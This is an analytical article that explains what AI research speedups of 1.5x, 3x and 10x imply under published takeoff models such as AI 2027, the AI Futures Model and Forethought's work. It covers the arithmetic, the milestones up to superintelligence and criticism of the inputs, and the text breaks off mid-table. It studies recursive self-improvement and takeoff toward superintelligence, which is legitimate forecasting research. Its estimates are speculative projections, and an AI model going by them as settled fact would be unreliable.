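# What AI research speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x would signify under published takeoff models

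## What a research speedup multiple measures

An AI research speedup is the pace of AI research with help from AI systems divided by the pace without it. At a speedup of 1.5x, a team with AI makes as much progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. Forecasters care about this number because a better AI system can do more of the work of building the next one. Several groups have published mathematical models of how far and how fast this feedback loop could run. They focus mainly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability.

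AI software research is a cycle in which a researcher picks an idea, writes code to test it, runs the test on a cluster of chips, studies the results and picks the next idea. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide these activities into selecting experiments and implementing them. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. Besides writing code faster, AI systems can look for bugs before a faulty experiment wastes computing time, or watch a run overnight and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Selecting experiments requires research taste, the skill of choosing what to test and drawing the right conclusions from the results. An AI that codes very well but lacks research taste speeds up only part of the cycle, and people still direct the research.

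### Computing power and software

AI models get better for two broad reasons. Developers use more computing power ("compute") to train and run them, and they find better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more out of the same compute. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of the coming years by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, attributes about half of current AI progress to it.

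AI assistance can speed up software progress much sooner than it can increase the supply of chips. A company can use a new algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they focus on software for this reason.

Forecasters put both sources of progress on one scale by using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures the growth in effective compute between two models by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms available when the older one was built. For example, if the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

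### The progress multiplier and its baseline

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress is with AI assistance than without it. AI 2027 gives the example of a company with a multiplier of 1.5, which makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. In a forecast that serves as a technical supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as the number N for which one week of work, with AI from after 2024 speeding up the research, equals N weeks of work without such AI.

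Their appendix defines what "without" AI help means. The company without AI help can still use AI systems in fixed roles, such as generating training data or serving as the subjects of experiments. It cannot use them to improve the training process or to devise or run experiments. Neither company can increase its compute by more than about 1%, so that the comparison isolates software. Both have the staff and chips that a leading developer would have if growth had continued on trend with no automation of research, regardless of what the real company has at the time.

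That last rule keeps the multiplier from rising just because a company lays off the researchers whose work AI now does. The multiplier would rise sharply if it were measured against the remaining staff, even though the AI had not changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their fixed baseline is inelegant, but they use it because they lack a better one.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares future software progress with the pace of 2020 to 2024, whereas AI 2027 compares progress with what unaided researchers would achieve at the time. If good ideas become harder to find, and growth in staff and chips does not make up for it, unaided researchers in some later year would progress more slowly than researchers did in 2020–2024. The same progress would then count as a larger multiple under AI 2027's definition than under Forethought's.

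The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time that experiments take to run, so a tool that makes coding a hundred times faster may yield a far smaller multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a year of unaided software progress takes eight months. With a multiplier of 3 it takes four months, and with 10 it takes about five weeks.

These figures describe relative speed, and they hold only while the multiplier lasts and there is progress left to make. AI 2027 gives an extreme example in which the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, has halved every year under human research, and the multiplier jumps to 100. The compute needed would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times, because AI researchers would run into the same diminishing returns and physical limits as human ones, only sooner. By the same arithmetic, if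 unaided researchers would reach those limits in five to ten years, a multiplier of 10 would shorten that to between six months and a year.

### From software progress to overall progress

The overall speedup counts growth in compute as well as software progress, and it is smaller than the progress multiplier as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its two factors add up. If software supplies a share *s* of progress, and AI multiplies the pace of software progress by *m* while leaving the growth of compute alone, then

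overall speedup = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*.

If software supplies half of all progress before AI assistance (*s* = 0.5), progress multipliers of 1.5, 3 and 10 give overall speedups of 1.25, 2 and 5.5. At a multiplier of 10, software would supply ten elevenths of all progress.

AI 2027 states the figure of one half for software's share without a derivation and Forethought assumes it, but some growth rates are consistent with it. Forethought puts the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that algorithms for pre-training (the long first phase of training, on large bodies of text) improve tenfold about every two years. That is a factor of about 3.2 a year, or half of the tenfold growth on a logarithmic scale. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, puts the growth of compute at threefold a year, which accounts for most of the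 rest. This comparison is more a consistency check than a measurement, and it leaves out gains made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and the tools built around a model, which would raise software's share.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's productivity claim about its Mythos model, puts software's share at two thirds. With that share, the same three multipliers give overall speedups of 1.33, 2.33 and 7. The choice of share makes little difference at 1.5x and changes the result by less than a third at 10x.

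Mistaking one quantity for the other is a greater danger. When METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a "3X acceleration", they meant that effective compute would grow at least as much, in relative terms, in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That is a year's progress every four months. If compute kept growing at its old rate and software initially accounted for half of progress, this would require a progress multiplier of 5. Forethought also describes three years of AI progress in one year, but it holds compute constant, so all the progress must come from software, which must advance six times as fast. "3x" can therefore mean a software multiplier of 3, 5 or 6. METR found signs that some participants interpreted its question differently from one another, despite a careful definition.

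A common shortcut is to estimate the software speedup by doubling the overall one. Kokotajlo and Lifland do this with a survey whose typical answer was an overall speedup of about 5x, and get 10x for software. The formula gives 9x, which is close enough given the other uncertainties. The shortcut fails for small speedups. For an overall speedup of 1.25x, it gives 2.5x for software, while the formula gives 1.5x.

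### From labour to software progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which a company would have to multiply its research workforce, with no AI assistance, to do as well as it does with AI. Redwood Research calls this parallel labour acceleration, and distinguishes it from serial labour acceleration, in which the existing staff do everything faster, including meetings. A serial gain is worth more than a parallel gain of the same size because many steps have to happen in order. Epoch AI argues in an essay on limits to parallel work that extra staff cannot remove the time needed for successive rounds of building and testing.

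*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, a successor to the AI 2027 forecast. According to one of its authors, the serial uplift in the model equals the square root of the parallel uplift, so four times as many programmers are worth as much as the original ones working twice as fast. If faster workers meant equally faster progress, research speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x would need parallel uplifts of 2.25x, 9x and 100x.

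Those three numbers are best read as minimums. Researchers who work faster still wait for experiments to run, so a serial uplift produces a smaller gain in software progress. Redwood Research estimates that, with experiment compute unchanged, the rate of software progress rises with serial labour to the power 0.55, and considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. In its worked example, a 4x serial uplift makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. If software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, the overall speedup is 1.75x.

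Applying both steps to parallel labour, the square root and then the power of 0.55, gives a combined exponent of about 0.28. Forethought gets a similar exponent of 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6, by multiplying 0.6 for the penalty on parallel work by 0.5 for the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. At 0.3, a progress multiplier of 1.5 needs a labour uplift of about 3.9, a multiplier of 3 needs about 39, and a multiplier of 10 needs more than 2,000. The square root alone, an exponent of 0.5, is near the top of Forethought's range, where a given labour uplift produces the most progress.

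The evidence for any of these exponents is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that 30 times as many researchers would make progress 3 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. An exponent of 0.3 gives 2.8 and a square root gives 5.5, so their interval includes both, but their central guess is closer to the first. A separate survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, and half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) comes from speed, which is more valuable than extra copies. Their answers averaged about 5x for overall progress, or roughly 10x for software, whereas a square root would give 30x. When the same people estimated each source of gain separately, their answers combined to about 14x overall, nearly three times their direct estimate. Five people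 answering a hypothetical question cannot settle an exponent, but their direct answers suggest that a square root alone overestimates the speedup.

An unrelated square root appears in Kwa's note, which asks what an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff produce would imply for their research. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs:

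research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. The root comes from coding's half share of the working day and has nothing to do with the penalty on parallel work. Kwa means 2.8x as a serial uplift, and using the same exponent of 0.55 turns it into research progress 1.8 times as fast. With software's share at one half, the overall speedup would be about 1.4x. One and the same situation can thus go by 8x, 2.8x, 1.8x or 1.4x, even before anyone asks (as Kwa and a colleague at METR do, with different answers) how much the additional code is worth.

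Staff surveys estimate how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. This figure can be well above the labour uplift, because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

The table puts the conversions side by side. The overall speedups assume that compute grows at its usual rate.

| Progress multiplier | Time for a year of unaided software progress | Overall speedup, software share one half | Overall speedup, software share two thirds | Labour uplift needed, square root alone | Labour uplift needed, Forethought's exponent of 0.3 |
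|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 8 months | 1.25x | 1.33x | 2.25x | about 3.9x |
| 3x | 4 months | 2x | 2.33x | 9x | about 39x |
| 10x | about 5 weeks | 5.5x | 7x | 100x | about 2,150x |

### The models and the questions they answer

The published models derive the multiple in different ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a ladder of AI systems, from a superhuman coder up to superintelligence, and estimate a multiplier for each rung. The AI Futures Model calculates the multiplier from the automation of coding, the research taste of AI systems and the supply of compute. Older models, including Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework and Epoch AI's GATE, start from the share of research tasks that AI can perform. GATE extends this approach to the whole economy. Forethought's model starts when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, and simulates the software progress that follows.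 The newest models, including the one Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham present for METR in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), are used to study whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself.

We can compare these models at 1.5x, 3x and 10x by asking what kind of AI system would produce the speedup, how far off full automation of AI research (including the choice of what to study) would then be, and whether progress would by then be accelerating even with human labour and computing power held fixed. A high multiple does not settle the last question, because research could run at a steady ten times its unaided pace without accelerating.

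## The AI 2027 milestones

In the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe four increasingly capable AI systems and estimate that they would have progress multipliers of 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x. Multipliers of 1.5x and 3x are below the estimate for the first system, and 10x is between the estimates for the first and second.

The first system is the superhuman coder. A company that had one could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include setting up experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same two requirements for all AI research, measured against the company's best human researcher, so it would fully automate AI research.

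A superintelligent AI researcher has the same speed and numbers but far more skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland define its lead over the company's best researcher as twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the superintelligent researcher's is worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence has a lead of this kind in every cognitive task, measured against the best and median professionals in each field.

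Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from the new AI and without more compute. They then shorten that time according to the multiplier.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans only (median and 80% interval) | Time to next milestone with AI help (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
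| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | – | – |

If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario, the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### The multipliers in the scenario

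The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its series of AI agents. All three reference speedups appear in it.

| Date in the scenario | System | Progress multiplier | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly, but does badly at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2x | As above, after further improvement |
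| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | Nearly matches top experts at research engineering; has the research taste of a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | Superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x | Runs most of the research, with high-level guidance from people |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AIs | 25x | The month in which the scenario places the superhuman AI researcher |
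| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | Surpasses every human at AI research and thinks about 50 times as fast |

At 1.5x, AI 2027 compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. At 3x, every OpenBrain researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. Government officials in the story later recall that a 2x or 3x speedup was easy to dismiss, as if the company had just hired good personal assistants.

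By the time the multiplier reaches 10, OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute and using another 25% for experiments. People write none of the code, and most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best researchers still can, because the AIs have not fully matched their research taste and planning. Without any people, research would slow by half, leaving a multiplier of about 5.

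In the scenario, full automation comes about a year and a half after the 1.5x speedup, seven months after 3x and two months after 10x. AI 2027 considers it plausible that the developments of 2027 would run up to five times faster or slower than it depicts. Within that range, the wait after 3x could last from six weeks to three years, and the wait after 10x from 12 days to ten months.

The scenario's multipliers do not exactly match the forecast's. Agent-3 reaches the superhuman coder milestone at 4x instead of the forecast's 5x, a small difference for numbers this uncertain. Agent-4's 50x is twice the forecast's multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, but Agent-4 is also faster than that milestone requires and more skilled than the best human.

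### How the forecast arrives at 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland start by assuming that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They ask how a company could use nearly unlimited coding labour to get more out of its limited compute and its human scientists.

The largest gain comes from moving compute between projects. A company normally spreads its chips over several teams, because chips reserved for one team would sit idle while that team wrote code. If the most important team usually has 20% of the chips, giving it all of them might make it only about 1.5 times as fast. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the same move could make the team about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this flexibility would speed up the company's research by 1.5x to 3x.

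Researchers would also redesign projects to use smaller experiments, and put more effort into work that needs little compute, such as complicated software built around a model (1.2x to 2x). They would waste less compute by finding bugs beforehand, stopping runs early and keeping the chips busier (another 1.2x to 2x). More elaborate experiments could test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations (1.1x to 1.5x). But the AI coders would all be copies of one another and share the same blind spots, which Kokotajlo and Lifland count as a factor of 0.8 to 1.

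Multiplying the midpoints of these five ranges (on a logarithmic scale) gives 5.8x, which matches the simulation's result. The simulation's 90% interval is 3.4x to 10x, so 3x lies just below the interval and 10x is at its top. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the chance that a superhuman coder would yield less than 3x is about 2%.

That 2% is too low to take at face value. The interval is as wide as it would be if errors in the five factors were independent, so that an overestimate of one tended to offset an underestimate of another. But three of the factors depend on how well coding labour can make up for scarce compute, and if Kokotajlo and Lifland are too optimistic about that, they are too optimistic about all three. The product is 1.9x with every factor at its lowest value and 18x with every factor at its highest. A superhuman coder that yields only a 3x speedup is therefore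 more plausible than the interval suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that their overall uncertainty is wider than the interval.

AI 2027 rounds its estimate of the speedup from a superhuman coder down to 5x, which it calls a guess. The speedup could be higher because the calculation leaves out that a superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. The reasons for rounding down are that there may be unforeseen bottlenecks and that the same method gives an implausibly high number when extended to the superhuman AI researcher.

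### Three routes to 25x

The implausible number was 417x, with a 90% interval of 130x to 1,900x. Kokotajlo and Lifland got it by multiplying the superhuman coder's 5x by seven factors. Four of these count gains in prioritisation, debugging, experiment size and experiment design again, this time from better judgement. Two more are for research taste, covering the quantity of thought (2x to 8x) and its quality (1.5x to 5x). The last is a reduction for lack of diversity (0.3 to 1).

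They discarded the 417x result because it felt too high, without identifying a specific fault. That casts doubt on the 5x, which rests on the same kind of reasoning. Multiplying many separately estimated gains can easily give too large a total, because two gains may partly overlap, or the first may leave little for the second to improve. This matters more as the number of gains grows, so the 5x, with five factors, is probably less inflated than the 417x. But the small correction from 5.8x to 5x may still not be enough.

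The second route begins with a thought experiment in which every researcher works 30 times as fast but the company has no more chips than before. Each researcher then has one thirtieth of the compute for every hour of their own work. To estimate the effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. They lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, where research needs more compute. Extending the estimate from a tenth to a thirtieth gave them 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7x. (The formula they give for this step, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), actually comes to 26%, which would make the result nearly 8x.)

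Three adjustments turn this figure into an estimate for a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply it by 3 because the company would have 30 times as many AI researchers as people, by 2.5 because all the AI researchers would be as good as the company's best researcher, and by 0.25 to 0.95 for the loss of diversity. The result is 26x, with a 90% interval of 8x to 139x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the factor of 2.5 from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25x, while they had expected 4x. Because real companies already employ some of the best people, they credited the AI researchers with half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

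The third route starts from the survey in which five AI company employees imagined 30 fast copies of every colleague. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress averaged about 5x and ranged from about 1.5x to 20x. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the corresponding 10x speedup for software and applied the same factor of 2.5, because the copies in the survey were only as good as the colleagues they copied. Their result is 24x, with a 90% interval of 5x to 112x.

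The range of answers matters more here than the average. If software accounts for half of normal progress, an overall speedup of 1.5x corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2, and an overall speedup of 20x to a multiplier of 39. The most cautious respondent therefore expected a multiplier below 3x from a company in which AI did all the research as well as the present staff do. To that respondent, a genuine 3x would suggest AI researchers better than today's human ones. The most optimistic respondent would see 3x as an early stage on the way to a much larger multiplier.

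Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third routes gave such similar results, and settled on 25x. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both routes include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor, both give about 10x. A 10x multiplier therefore has two meanings in the forecast. It is roughly what full automation would yield if the AI researchers were only as good as the company's existing staff, but in the scenario the company reaches 10x while its best people are still doing useful work.

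### From coder to researcher

How close 10x is to full automation depends largely on how hard it is to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of an AI researcher's job, since people are poor at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI. They give a 25% chance that it lacks only suitable training, which would need no more compute than before and which human engineers could provide in about two years. They give a 30% chance that the training would need much more compute, so researchers would first have to make the algorithms more efficient. The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle, such as an AI needing too much data to learn how to do research, or the difficulty of judging whether research is good. They estimate that each of the last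 two cases would take about five years of human work.

Leaving aside the 15%, they summarise these cases as a median of four years. The multiplier does not stay at 5 while the work goes on, because each improvement makes the AI a better researcher. In a footnote they say that they interpolate exponentially between 5 and 25. If *x* is the share of the work already done, the multiplier is then

*m*(*x*) = 5 × 5^*x*.

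Dividing each small piece of the four years by the multiplier at that point, and adding up the pieces, gives the total time:

(4 / ln 5) × (1/5 − 1/25) ≈ 0.40 years, or just under five months.

The multiplier reaches 10 when 5^*x* = 2, which is 43% of the way through the work. The time that remains is

(4 / ln 5) × (1/10 − 1/25) ≈ 0.15 years, or a little under two months.

This agrees with the scenario, where two months pass between 10x in June 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher in August.

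The published results fit the same formula. As first published, AI 2027 gave a median of about 3.5 human-only years, lower than four because of the chance that no work remains, and estimated that the crossing would take about four months, compared with 4.2 months from the formula. At the slow end, the formula converts ten years of human work to almost exactly one year, close to the forecast's 90th percentile of 0.95 years.

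In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) meant to use a slightly different rule. It interpolates the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, because a multiplier of 1 means no help at all. The choice of rule hardly matters between 5x and 25x. Under their rule, the multiplier takes 0.41 years to rise from 5x to 25x and reaches 10x after 45% of that time.

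Subtracting 1 from the multiplier before interpolating matters a great deal when the multiplier is low. Lifland and Jurkovic later found that their code had left out this step. In their example, where the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the value at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error moved their median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 5 with the superhuman coder, the intended rule puts 1.5x at 44% of the way and 3x at 81%, while the faulty code puts them at 20% and 66%. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore signifies more progress toward the superhuman coder under the intended rule than under the original code.

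Lifland and Jurkovic expected software progress to run 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once AI agents reached the ceiling of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR on which people spend up to eight hours. A 1.5x speedup is near the top of that range. Such agents would sometimes complete hours of work with little help, but would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. The two thought the agents might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that software progress might be only 15% faster as a result because compute is limited.

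The worked example and the forecast both treat the multipliers of 5 and 25 as known. Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty in the multipliers among the things they had no time to model, so the ranges around their dates reflect only uncertainty in how much work remains. If the coder instead yielded 3.4x and the researcher 8x, the low ends of the intervals from the first decomposition and the second route, four years of human work would take about nine and a half months, and the company would achieve full automation before it reached 10x. At the high ends, 10x and 139x, the company would reach 10x as soon as it had a superhuman coder, and the same work would take about seven weeks. The forecast's estimates therefore allow the company to reach 10x when it gets a superhuman coder, between then and full automation, or after full automation.

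The meaning of full automation is also somewhat ambiguous. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that an AI able to replace the company's median researcher would probably arrive up to three months before the superhuman coder, because its strength in coding would make up for mediocre research taste. By that lower standard, AI could do the whole job before the multiplier reached 5. At 10x, AI would still have to match the judgement of the best researchers.

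### Beyond the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland again used their survey of eight people to estimate the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher. Respondents thought that a company whose staff all had the best person's research taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had median taste. A superintelligent researcher is defined as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. Applying the 3.25x gain twice gives about 10x, so they multiplied 25x by 10. For superintelligence they multiplied by a further 8, which they had reduced from a larger number because they expected returns to research to fall over time.

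The AI 2027 takeoff forecast puts 19 years of human work between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher. It derives this figure from the rule that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI's work by a fixed factor. It assumes that AI needs ten years of research to match the median researcher and five more to match the best, so the second step multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so effort has to grow by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. The result is sensitive to the five-year assumption. If the step from median to best took ten years, the next would take 60.

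This rule also shows whether progress in the forecast accelerates on its own. With a fixed workforce, unaided progress slows by a third as cumulative research effort grows from 10 to 15. Over roughly the same stretch the multiplier rises fivefold, so actual progress becomes more than three times as fast. This acceleration is self-sustaining, since it happens without growth in compute or human labour, and it is well under way at 10x. But Kokotajlo and Lifland supplied the rising multipliers as inputs, so the forecast illustrates such an acceleration rather than testing whether it would happen. The forecast also starts at the superhuman coder, so it doesn't show whether progress at 1.5x or 3x could sustain itself.

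Critics have asked why the multiplier would not level off before 1,000x. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it must level off somewhere, but are very unsure where. They argue that research taste varies widely even among people at the top of the field, with no sign of a ceiling, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the limit of what is possible. They call this reasoning highly speculative, and it has little bearing on speedups up to 10x.

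### Objections to the inputs

The surveys are small and informal. Five people answered one, six answered another, and eight friends of the authors answered the third. A Twitter poll drew 185 responses, but it was about the effect of having more compute, while the calculation depends on the effect of having less. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that such data are better than nothing. In December 2025 they added a notice that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. That is a fair reason to publish a guess, but the range around 25x still spans more than a factor of ten in both routes they trusted.

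The estimates of human-only time are even less well supported. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the numbers, and Lifland extrapolated from them to later milestones. Calendar time is proportional to these estimates, so if the gap between coder and researcher were eight years of human work rather than four, the two months after 10x would become nearly four months. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom the authors consulted, expected a slower takeoff. Their median for this gap was 0.55 years rather than 0.3, and their upper estimate was 2.1 years.

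Other criticism has focused on the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of its methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland gave 45% weight, and Jurkovic 40%, to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. Lifland defended this on AXRP by arguing that AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. He concedes that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that he relied partly on intuition.

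Lifland also describes a mistake in how that forecast handled diminishing returns. It assumed that AI which doubles researchers' productivity makes software progress twice as fast as it was before. But once the easier discoveries are gone, researchers without AI would be slower than before, so doubling their pace gives less than twice the earlier rate. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its human-only years already reflect how slowly people would progress from that stage onward. Those years and the multiplier refer to the same point in time, so dividing the years by the multiplier is valid.

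The best-known critique of the timelines forecast is by the pseudonymous writer titotal. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that he and his colleagues changed the model in response. An earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had also led him to find problems in it. Lifland accepted only some of titotal's technical objections, and he rejected as too dismissive nearly all of the arguments that such forecasts have little value. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland and Jurkovic published revisions that moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 under one method and from 2028 to 2030 under the other.

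These corrections affect the dates in the scenario much more than the multiples. If the superhuman coder arrives later, 3x and 10x also arrive later, but the estimate that such a system would yield about 5x does not change. The 5x and 25x estimates both depend on the factor-by-factor guesses about research inside an AI company, and the 25x also depends on a handful of survey answers. The AI Futures Model replaced both forecasts in December 2025.

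## The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner built the model to cover the period from the present day to superintelligence. The earlier takeoff forecast took a multiplier for each milestone as an input, but this model calculates the multiplier at every moment from the amount of coding AI can do, the research taste of AI systems and the compute available for experiments.

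The AI Futures Model divides AI progress into three stages and uses the same equations for all of them. In the first, AI automates coding until it reaches the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the second, AI develops research taste until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

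Both milestones are easier to reach than their counterparts in AI 2027. An automated coder, running on 5% of a company's compute, only has to match the output of today's human coders working without AI. AI 2027's superhuman coder also had to be far faster and more numerous. Lifland told AXRP that people would still be useful for coding when the automated coder arrived. The new superhuman AI researcher must be an automated coder and match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best, but it no longer has to be faster or more numerous than that staff.

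Beyond full automation, the model keeps two milestones from AI 2027, the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. It adds a third, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's step from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough, according to the post.

### Automating coding

The model measures AI capability in effective compute. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo guessed that an automated coder would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. The simulation then calculates when a company would have enough effective compute, given the growth of its chips and staff and the help it gets from AI.

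On the way there, AI does a growing share of the coding. The model divides coding into many tasks, and the share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People move to the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another, so the tasks left to people hold back the rest. With the model's default setting, if AI did a share *f* of the tasks at negligible cost, the effective coding workforce would grow by a factor of

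1 / (1 − *f*)^1.5.

In the model, AI that did half of all coding tasks would be equivalent to having 2.8 times as many coders. At 90% the factor is 32, and at 99% it is 1,000. A company could therefore hand most of its coding tasks to AI and still have only a small labour uplift. The factor measures additional coders working in parallel. The model takes roughly its square root to convert it into how much faster the existing staff would work.

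### Combining coding, compute and research taste

Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run:

X = [α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

X is the rate of experiments, L is serial coding labour, and K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65 (because extra compute has diminishing returns). All three equal 1 for today's company without AI help. The weight α reflects the importance of compute. The exponent ρ, with a median estimate of −0.155, makes labour and compute complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

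Because ρ is negative, the coding labour term shrinks towards zero as coding labour grows, so X can't rise above α^(1/ρ). Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would give a speedup of about 15x if research taste stayed at today's level, which implies α ≈ 0.66. With this value, doubling serial coding labour makes research 1.26 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it only twice as fast.

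Research taste, T, has a simpler effect. A company with twice the taste gets twice as much from each experiment, so research effort is R = T × X. Software efficiency S then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R,

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The progress multiplier compares a company that has AI help with one that lacks it, at the same level of software efficiency. S therefore cancels, and

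progress multiplier = (X with AI / X without AI) × (T with AI / T without AI).

The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average once AI has filled those positions. This average rises slowly at first as AI's taste improves. AI with the median researcher's taste would raise the average by only about 12%, because it would replace only the weaker half of the staff, while AI with the best researcher's taste would multiply it by 3.4.

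The averaging rule is questionable because a few people with excellent taste can set the direction for a whole company, so they may already contribute more than their share of the average. If so, replacing everyone else would add less than the model assumes. But an AI with excellent taste might also find ways to run experiments with less compute, which would raise the ceiling on X.

### Where 1.5x, 3x and 10x fall

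Placing the three speedups in the model requires knowing the coding uplift at the automated coder milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts this uplift at 32x in the model's median case. Kokotajlo prefers 20x, because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI to complete coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Under Kokotajlo's settings in the December post, AI has the research taste of a median researcher when serial coding labour reaches about 10x.

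The multipliers in the following table are hand calculations from the equations, with experiment compute held at today's level. They are not outputs of the published simulations, which also include growth in compute and staff.

| Stage | Serial coding labour | Company's average taste, relative to human staff | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 (coding uplift of 2x) | 1.4x | 1x | 1.1x |
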